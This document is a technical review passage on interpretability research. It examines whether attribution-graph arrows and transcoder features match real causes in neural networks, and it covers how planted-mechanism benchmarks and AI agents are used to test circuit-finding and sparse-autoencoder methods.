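Finding the same feature in two trained models would not show where it comes from. Bricken and colleagues matched features from two separately trained one-layer models by how similarly they responded to the same text. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But both models processed the same kind of text, and a feature for "Stark" would probably also appear in two random networks.

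The same matching method would be more informative if researchers compared each feature from a trained network with the most similar feature in the dictionaries of several randomized networks. A close match would suggest that the text is enough to produce the feature. If SAEs with different random starts repeatedly found a feature in the trained network but never in the randomized ones, training would be its most likely source. Researchers would still have to intervene on the feature to learn whether the model uses it.

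## Do the arrows in an attribution graph match causes in the model?

Researchers calculate the arrows of an attribution graph in a replacement model, so an arrow can be exactly right about the replacement and still be wrong about the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, found no dedicated audit of the faithfulness of attribution graphs comparable to the audits of sparse autoencoders. It adds that cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features with similar top examples and promoted tokens can have different causal effects, so readers can't check an arrow by reading the dashboards of the two features it connects.

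### How an arrow gets its weight

The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues start from a CLT. At each layer ℓ it reads the residual stream x and computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

where E_ℓ contains the patterns that the features look for, and JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold. The CLT then predicts the output of that layer's MLP from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

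ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ.

Each D contains the directions that one layer's features write into layer ℓ. Training penalises reconstruction error and active features, as it does for an SAE. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The lowest error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%.

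For the prompt under study, the corrected replacement adds the missing part of each prediction, y − ŷ, as a constant, and keeps the attention patterns and the normalization factors, which rescale activations, at their original values. The input to every feature is then a plain sum, and each arrow is one term in it:

arrow(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t).

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature. The virtual weight w is the sum over every route from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, excluding routes through other features. Suppose a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a "say D_" feature. The arrow between them then has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the other arrows into "say D_" add up to 3, its total input is 5, and removing "Digital" from the corrected replacement lowers it to 3. Some arrows start at error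 nodes, which represent the constants. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a reader can't trace a path back past one.

To prune the graph, the researchers take the absolute value of every arrow and scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If N is the resulting table of arrows, the influence of each node on each other node is

N + N² + N³ + …,

where N² covers routes of two arrows, N³ routes of three, and so on. By default they keep the nodes that carry roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows that carry about 98% of what remains. They chose these thresholds by hand. Because of the absolute values, a node that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it. On another acronym prompt, the default left 55 nodes and a stricter standard of 95% left 236. The researchers then group the remaining features by hand, which adds the choices of label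 and grouping discussed earlier.

### From the "DAG" graph to the model

The corrected replacement reproduces the model's output on the prompt exactly, but it would do so no matter how bad the CLT was, because a constant is added to make up for each error. If an MLP outputs 10 and the CLT predicts 7, the constant is 3. If the CLT predicts 0, the constant is 10. The outputs are certain to match whether or not the mechanisms are the same, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence that they are.

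The replacement model and the original model can produce different outputs once something changes. Suppose an intervention raises the CLT's prediction from 7 to 9. The replacement model still adds the constant 3, so it outputs 12, but the real MLP might output 10 or 15. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the original model to test whether the arrows match causes in it.

For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for each word suppressed the features for its initial. The "say DA_" group weakened when they reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts. Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the answer "DAG". The "say _A" group contains a single feature, which did have an effect when the researchers increased the intervention to five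 times the feature's original activation.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were almost certain to confirm direct arrows, such as the one from "Digital" to "say D_". With attention frozen, the direct effect runs through the same fixed weights that the researchers used to calculate the arrow. The real test is whether suppressing "Digital" also weakens "say DA_" and, in turn, "DAG". The acronym results support that longer path.

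### How well the arrows predict other interventions

The uncorrected replacement predicts the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases. To leave out easy tokens, the researchers tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The test is also hard because a single mistake anywhere in the replacement can change the final token. But it compares only outputs, so it provides little evidence about how the model reached them.

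A more direct test compares the graph's influence scores with ablations. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn and measured the effect on the features downstream. The Spearman rank correlation between influence and effect size was 0.72, so features with more influence in the graph tend to have larger effects in the model. But influence has no sign, so the researchers also ignored the sign of the effects. The correlation therefore doesn't test whether the graph correctly distinguishes features that promote others from features that suppress them.

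*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tests the signs of arrows in a related kind of graph, whose features summarise whole turns of a conversation. The test covered only the 40 strongest arrows between layers in each graph. Their signs matched the observed effects nearly 100% of the time overall, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. Their sizes matched less well in longer conversations.

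Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the corrected replacement and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The match got worse with every further layer, and the replacement's prediction of the size of the change could be badly wrong. A long path through a graph therefore deserves less confidence than a single step. CLTs with more features reconstructed activations better but were slightly less faithful on this test, so lower reconstruction error is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers froze attention in both models, which leaves out any effect that works by changing where the model attends.

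### Coarse checks and a fairer control

The checks in the published case studies are even looser. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features and test only whether other groups and the model's answer change in the expected direction. They also try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. Choosing the best range would make a random group of features look more important too, so a fair control has to go through the same search.

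Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, came close to this. They automatically grouped the features of Gemma 2 2B by their responses to several related prompts, and let attention change during the interventions. In one task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. They suppressed the groups for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model's text contained the start of the second state's capital. For each pair of states, they searched for the intervention strength and combination of groups that worked best, and ran a similar search for the random controls.

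The swaps worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Swapping the same number of random features from the same layers worked for 0.7%. Swapping features chosen only for their high influence in the graph worked for 4.2%, so influence alone is a poor guide to what a feature does. The original swaps worked for 77.8% of pairs in a task about book authors, but only 18.9% in one about painters.

These results support the groups, but not necessarily the arrows between them. A swap could include the features that directly promote the new capital. Making the model output "Austin" by amplifying "say Austin" does not test an arrow from "Texas" to "Austin".

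How researchers select graphs also matters. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied circuit tracing to image-generating models and reported inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, not because an intervention later succeeded. In ten of the experiments, the people who labelled the images did not know which ones came from an intervention.

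### What frozen attention hides

Some graphs miss the most interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph's arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the answer are correct, but they don't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

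Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. When the model was asked what year World War II ended and chose option B, 1945, the graph led from the letter B in the question to the letter B in the answer. A model that had guessed B could produce much the same graph.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score for how much one should attend to the other. If the features at the two tokens have activations aᵢ and bⱼ and directions uᵢ and vⱼ, the score is

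Σ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ),

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors, where W is a table of weights belonging to the head. Each term shows how much one pair of features adds to the score.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers turned down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only in the calculation of where those heads attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other common names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to intervene on about 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads took over when the first ones stopped attending to "Sally". When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Freezing attention can therefore hide the backup heads that make a real model robust.

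For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to features for a correct answer. Kamath and colleagues moved those features from option B to A or C to confirm their role. They could not work out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes blocked the path.

To follow attention one layer at a time, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs. As a result, effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, and an arrow may hold only very close to the original prompt. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. After this training, 3.4 times fewer heads were needed to account for 90% of an average arrow. The simpler graph describes the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

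A standard graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would not have shown them.

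### A transcoder that memorizes what the model does not

Toy models show that an arrow can be wrong even when nothing is missing. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, took a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these two parts for each number. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised p and produced the whole output at once, although p is nothing special to the network.

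The penalty for active features favors memorization because the correct method needs three features for p, one for each 1, while a memorized answer needs only one. In Olah's experiments, memorization depended on how often p appeared multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

The transcoder's output matches the network's on p, but the causes differ. Suppose the memorizing feature has the value x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 and adds it to each of the first three outputs. For p it gives (1, 1, 1), as the network does. If x₂ rises to 1.1, the network outputs (1, 1.1, 1), but the feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A graph based on this transcoder would show the second input affecting the first and third outputs, though in the network it affects neither.

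Olah proposes training the transcoder to match both the network's outputs and its Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. This removed the memorizing feature, though it left some others slightly distorted. A transcoder can artificially match the Jacobian by using features with large weights that are barely active. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where one neuron helps represent several features and some of the Jacobian is a side effect of this sharing. He presents all of this as preliminary, with low confidence.

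*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports how closely six public transcoders for Gemma 3 match the Jacobians of the real MLPs. In late layers they scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on cosine similarity than a much simpler replacement that keeps only some of the model's own neurons. Almost all of the transcoders' success came from features that closely resemble single neurons.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

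CLTs have a further way to go wrong, because their features can write to later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer checks the differences:

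e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If both pairs differ, two of the first-layer values are 1 and i is 1. If only one pair differs, i is 0.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final result, so an attribution graph would show one step where the network takes two. When i is 1, deleting the active intermediate value e changes i to 0 in the network but would not affect the CLT's shortcut. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered the second step.

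The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it depends on the length of all the vectors a feature writes, joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4, or 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4, so the CLT can usually lower the penalty by replacing later features with an early one.

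The network has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table would be much harder for a language model to learn. The same bias seems to appear with real models, though. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the word "sell" in a standard software licence. The CLT graph suggested pure memorization. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these made the model write "selling" instead. In an invented licence, the same change pushed the model towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing". This is good evidence that the verb features matter, but the true circuit is unknown, so the per-layer graph may have errors too.

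The researchers suggest separately penalising what a feature writes to each layer, or limiting how many layers it can reach, but they had not systematically tested either change. A simpler precaution is to compare the CLT and per-layer graphs of the same prompt and intervene where they disagree.

### Features that switch on or off

An arrow may also fail to match a cause in the model because an intervention changes which features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK SAEs, which score every feature, keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero. A standard attribution graph adjusts the features that were active before the intervention and leaves the others at zero.

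Suppose there are three features, k = 2, and an intervention lowers B's score by 0.2 and raises C's by 0.1.

| Feature | Score before | Activation before | Score after | Activation after | Graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| C | 2.9 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The scores hardly move, yet B switches off and C switches on. Li measures the error as the distance between the predicted and true activations, divided by the size of the true change. Here that is

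√(2.8² + 3²) / √(3² + 3²) ≈ 0.97,

hardly better than the 1 that a prediction of no change would get. Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to the scores of all features, active or not, and then chooses the top k again. In this example it is exactly right.

In five public pairs of sparse autoencoders for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. On the main pair, the margin graph reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121.

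Li then used the predicted activations to predict how the model's preference between a correct and an incorrect verb form would change. The margin graph did worse, with an average error of 0.285 against 0.146 for the standard graph. Predicting no change gave an average error of 0.237. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the model's activations than occurred. In the model, a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess, but Li's prediction kept the reconstruction error fixed.

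An arrow can therefore correctly show which features switch on but poorly predict what the model will do. If B and C stand for nearly the same thing, replacing one with the other looks like a large change in the graph but may barely affect the model. The problem was much smaller with ReLU features, which increase gradually from zero instead of jumping. Ameisen and colleagues' JumpReLU features can also jump, but Li did not test them. Someone who needs to know only how the features change can often run the model again. For a typical set of 48 interventions on a fast graphics processor, rerunning the model took 2.93 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph.

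### Planning, with the conditions stated first

One correct arrow is not enough evidence that a model plans. Lindsey and colleagues had found a "rabbit" feature active before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet ending in "rabbit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this planning. The internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or idea later, and it must also cause the model to write words in between that prepare for that word or idea. For example, a model may already represent "Austin" after "The capital of Texas", but this isn't planning, because the model would write "is" next anyway.

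They tested the conditions on Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an accountant". The choice of "an" over "a" depends on a word the model has not yet written. In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" lead to features that promote "an".

Removing the planning features made the correct "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". This fits the explanation, because the models choose "a" by default. Removing random features sometimes did harm too, but boosting them did not help.

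Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly. When they changed these features again while holding all the others fixed, the effects were much weaker. Much of the influence must therefore pass through other features, as the graph shows. The method does not automatically confirm indirect effects like this one.

Couplets met only one of the two conditions for planning. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of around 60%. To test whether the models had prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the line the models wrote under the intervention. The new rhyme was no easier to reach from this line than from the original. The researchers would have counted the couplets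 as planning if they had required only that an early feature affect the final word.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between places where researchers can read the coming rhyme from the activations and places where changing the activations changes the rhyme. Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that even a successful intervention can be easy to misread. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, interventions on the planned word had worked only at the line break before the second line. Jacopin repeated the experiment with four open models and six CLTs. The effect was again confined to one position, but this was almost always the last token before the rhyme, where a feature can promote the word directly. Random features also had their greatest effect there, though it was much weaker.

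When Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that rhymed differently, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. A plot with one sharp peak is therefore weak evidence of planning unless the peak is in the right place. Jacopin does not regard this as a refutation, because the open models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and the method for finding features favoured ones that directly promote a word.

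### What would settle whether an arrow is causal

Suppose a graph shows a path from A to B to C. To test it, researchers should change A in the original model, let the attention patterns change in response, and measure C. They should then make the same change to A while holding B at its original value, and measure C again. The usual precautions apply, including a prediction fixed in advance, random controls and new prompts.

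If C falls by 4 the first time and by 1 the second, about three-quarters of the effect depends on B. If C falls by 4 both times, A affects C by some other route and the path in the graph is wrong. In the Boolean network, this test would reveal the CLT's shortcut. Changing an input while holding e, f, g and h fixed cannot affect i, although the CLT connects the inputs directly to i.

If the result holds only with attention frozen, the arrow describes one part of the computation, and the rest of the model may counteract that part's effect in a normal run.

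Testing an arrow takes only a few extra runs of the model, but a pruned graph can have tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers could test a random sample and report how many passed, which would let readers estimate the error rate among the untested arrows.

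## Do the methods find a mechanism that was planted?

An intervention can show that an arrow in a diagram is wrong, but it seldom shows what the correct diagram would be. Researchers therefore plant a known mechanism and check whether a method finds it. Some design the training data so that a network has to rely on a certain part of the input. Others put a known program into the network. To test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), researchers can skip the network and generate activations from features they have chosen.

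### Dogs in bamboo forests

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their benchmark, BAM, has 1,000 images for each pairing of ten objects with ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed the objects to check what each network depended on. The object network's accuracy fell from 91% to about 10%, the same as guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good heatmap should therefore give a pasted dog more importance for the object network than for the scene network, and this can be tested without knowing exactly how important the dog is to either.

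Yang and Kim also tested heatmaps on a single network. The scene network does slightly better without the dog, so the dog should get a lower score than the scenery it covers. In another test, they adjusted the dog's pixels until adding the dog barely changed the network's output, then checked whether the heatmap highlighted it anyway.

Among the heatmaps, Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast between the two networks. The plain gradient showed little contrast, but both it and Grad-CAM did well on the other two tests. In over 80% of images, most other methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, gave much more importance to the dog that had no effect than to the scenery.

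A finer version of the experiment varied how useful the dog was for recognizing the scene. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them cut the network's accuracy on those forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten scenes, removing them hardly changed the accuracy. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely tracked this decline in usefulness, while guided backpropagation showed the dog's outline throughout.

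### Forcing a network to use the clue

A network can ignore a planted clue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to BAM in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, since a network could recognise a bamboo forest by the bamboo alone. Yang and Kim's removal test partly answers the objection, because the drop to 78% shows that their network did use the dog. But the test has to be repeated for every network.

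Zhou and colleagues instead made the original evidence useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. A network that looks only at the bird then has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r),

which is 50% when r is 0.5. Next, they added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred patch, to every image whose new label was positive. A network that is right 95% of the time must be detecting the artefact. With 200 test images, the chance of doing so well by guessing is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. The network might also recognise the negative images by the missing watermark, so the place where the watermark would have been counts as correct for both classes.

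They scored each heatmap by the share of its total importance that fell in the correct region F:

Attr(F) = (sum of |sᵢ| over F) / (sum of |sᵢ| over the whole image),

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. Of 100 networks, 70 had an accuracy above 95%, and for these the share should be close to 1. None of the five heatmap methods came close consistently. The best was SHAP, which divides credit among parts of the image as if they were players in a game. It put 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A random heatmap would put 40% there, so SHAP found the artefact but also gave a good deal of credit to pixels that carried no information about the label by themselves.

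A share of 1 may be too strict a standard for some artefacts. A network may detect an unusually bright patch by comparing it with the rest of the image, in which case the rest of the image matters too. This reasoning applies less to a watermark, which a network can recognise without that comparison.

### What the radiologist sees and what the model uses

Zhou and colleagues introduce their method with a medical example. A network learns to detect cancer from X-rays that come from a general hospital and a cancer centre, and the cancer centre puts a small timestamp on its images. The network may learn to look for tumours or for the timestamp. If radiologists outline the tumour on an X-ray, their outline describes the input, so it is the same whichever the network learned.

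| The network relies on | The heatmap highlights | Agrees with the radiologists | Faithful to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tumour | The tumour | Yes | Yes |
| The tumour | The timestamp | No | No |
| The timestamp | The tumour | Yes | No |
| The timestamp | The timestamp | No | Yes |

A heatmap that misses the tumour may therefore be correct, and it may be the only sign that the network is using the wrong evidence. The network may also be using the wrong evidence when the heatmap highlights the tumour. Researchers have often overlooked the difference between locating the tumour and showing what the network uses. Zhou and colleagues criticise an earlier study for comparing a cancer model's explanations with what scientists know about the disease, because an accurate model may rely on something else.

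Radiologists' outlines are still a good test of whether a system can point doctors to tumours. But if the system does badly, we can't tell from the outlines whether the network or the heatmap is at fault. Researchers could settle what the network relies on by planting the timestamp and making the tumour useless as a clue, as in the bird experiment.

### A program inside a transformer

To test a circuit diagram, researchers need to know the model's intermediate steps, not just which part of the input matters, which is enough to test a heatmap. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "xacx", an MLP first marks each x, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Each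 variable has its own place in the residual stream, so a researcher knows exactly what a method should find.

These networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), they often have more layers than they need and a much wider residual stream than usual. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream. For the x-counting program, they could go from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance. But a compressed network for sorting numbers stored each number's target position differently, so the program no longer described the network exactly. The network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's.

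Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, took another route and trained ordinary networks to respond to interventions as a program would. They swapped a variable in the program and the matching part of the network, and penalised any difference between the results. This isn't quite enough. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the network adds up three parts:

A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x.

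For x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Swapping in A from a run with x = 4 gives 14, which matches the program. But swapping in B from that run gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although B should have no effect on the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalised any change in the output when they swapped parts outside the circuit.

On 16 of these networks, ACDC performed best. It tests connections by removing them and keeps those that affect the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates these effects from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but EAP with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network it can switch off. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits people had found by hand, had not found a clear difference between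 ACDC and subnetwork probing.

Planting a circuit also lets researchers see what kind of mistakes a method makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that between 72% and 81% of the errors that three methods made on InterpBench were missing connections rather than invented ones. EAP with integrated gradients made about 2.2 errors per network, of which about 1.65 were missing connections. So on networks like these, an arrow in a diagram is better evidence that a connection exists than a missing arrow is that it doesn't.

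### MIB's planted circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on one planted circuit and on four trained language models. Their benchmark has two tracks. In the first, a method ranks a model's components or connections by importance for a task, such as choosing the indirect object or answering a multiple-choice question. The researchers then build circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking, replace everything else with values from a different prompt, and compute

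f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the logit difference. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. If f is 1.5 for half the range of sizes and 0.5 for the other half, CPR is 1, as it would be for a perfect copy of the model, but CMD is 0.5.

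Neither score requires knowing the true circuit. For the planted circuit, the researchers could instead calculate an AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks true connections above false ones.

| Method | Planted circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small, indirect objects (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
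| EAP, values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, values chosen to do least harm | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Information flow routes, which use no interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |
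| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 and the worst on the planted circuit. Across the ten methods, excluding the random ranking, the rank correlation between success on GPT-2 and success on the planted circuit is about zero. Without exact patching, it rises only to about 0.3.

The two columns come from different networks, so their results could differ even if both were accurate. There is also only one planted circuit. A random ranking should average 0.5 but scored 0.44 here, which suggests that small differences in the planted-circuit column mean little. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may have lowered its score. Even so, a method's good faithfulness score on GPT-2 is poor evidence that it would find a known circuit in another network.

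In the second track, a researcher names a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices, and uses a method to find features that carry it. The method succeeds if swapping those features changes the model's output as predicted. Distributed alignment search did best. For the answer's position in Llama 3.1 8B, its average accuracy across layers was 77%, compared with 66% for a selection of ordinary neurons and 58% for a selection of SAE features. It was the only method that used the variable to learn its features, rather than just to select from existing ones.

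No method found a convincing variable for the carried one when models add numbers. Nobody planted this variable, so the methods may have missed it, or the models may add in another way. The addition experiment in *Parasite Features* somewhat supports the second explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B added almost as well after the researchers removed the direction that supposedly represented the carry.

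### A winning score of 5.6

Later entries have improved the scores but give little evidence about whether the circuits are right. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which four teams entered ten methods. Combining several methods gave the best CPR, and dropping connections whose effects changed sign between samples gave especially good CMD. There was no overall winner, and the results give no planted-circuit scores for the new entries. In the second track, flexible non-linear methods beat distributed alignment search, but the organisers warn that such methods can find variables that are not in the model, as Sutter and colleagues did in random networks.

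*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported first place on MIB's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the next entry. Its method, MAttr, learns a single ranking by training on circuits of many sizes. A circuit that copied the model perfectly at every size would score 1. A score of 5.6 means the isolated circuits favored the right answer several times as strongly as the full model did over much of the range of sizes.

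Arora and colleagues themselves point out that f has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for low ones at others, and that large circuits dominate CPR. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because f has to rise from roughly 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. They propose another measure that gives small circuits more weight and counts how often the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, so overshooting adds nothing to the score.

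Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, replied in October with a method that beat MAttr's published circuits on CMD. They also measured how much removing the circuit hurts the model's performance on the task being studied and on other tasks. A component used in many tasks can look essential to one of them. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several such measures separately because they can disagree.

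### Agents as circuit explainers

A correct circuit diagram still needs correct labels for its parts. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave AI agents 84 of InterpBench's circuits and asked what each part does. The researchers worked out the right description of each of the 163 parts from the original program. For every part, the agent looks at activations, proposes a role and writes code to test it with interventions. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again. Finally, it chooses one of five general roles for each part and describes the whole task.

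| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General role correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of specific description (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The general roles are the easiest to get right, since an agent that always answered "mapper", the most common role, would be correct 44% of the time. The best agent scored only 0.59 on the specific descriptions, which are closer to what a researcher writes on an attribution graph. The agents also saw examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and could have guessed some tasks from these without looking inside. A correct general label is weak evidence, since Qwen chose the right role for two-thirds of the parts but seldom described them well.

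The stronger models' first guesses usually fitted their observations. The models more often went wrong later, through incomplete tests, code that failed or questions they left unresolved. Newer models would probably do better, particularly at running code.

Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object circuit because an agent might remember the published answer. They then tested agents on a circuit that nobody had planted, which adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Claude explained 8 of its 10 parts correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. These results are encouraging, but other researchers had already published that circuit, so memory could have helped.

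### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

SAEs allow an even more direct test, because researchers can invent the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes artificial activations of the form

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ,

where the fᵢ are 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, bᵢ is 1 when feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features are active at a time. The researchers gave each SAE a dictionary of 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the truth. They compared each true direction with the nearest one in the SAE.

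| Frequencies of the features | SAE type | Variance explained | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | TopK | – | 99.9% |
| Equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 67% | Almost none |
| Varied | TopK | About 71% | 43% |
| Varied | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 71% | 7–9% |

When feature frequencies varied, the most common features were active in about 6 of every 100 examples and the rarest in about 3 of every million. The most common 9% accounted for roughly 60% of all activity, and the rarest half for less than 1%. So an SAE can miss most of the features and lose little accuracy. The features it misses may be the ones a safety researcher cares about, since dangerous requests are presumably rare.

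Frequency cannot explain the failures when all the features are equally common. There, the trouble is that many dictionaries can describe the same activations fairly well. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given activation, so it accounts for about 12% of the activation's squared length. Choosing the best direction for the remainder, and repeating this until there are 20, leaves about

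0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.08

of the original. With an ideal search, a completely wrong dictionary could thus explain about nine-tenths of the activations. An SAE can't search this way, because it picks its features in a single step, but it can adjust its directions during training to make up for that.

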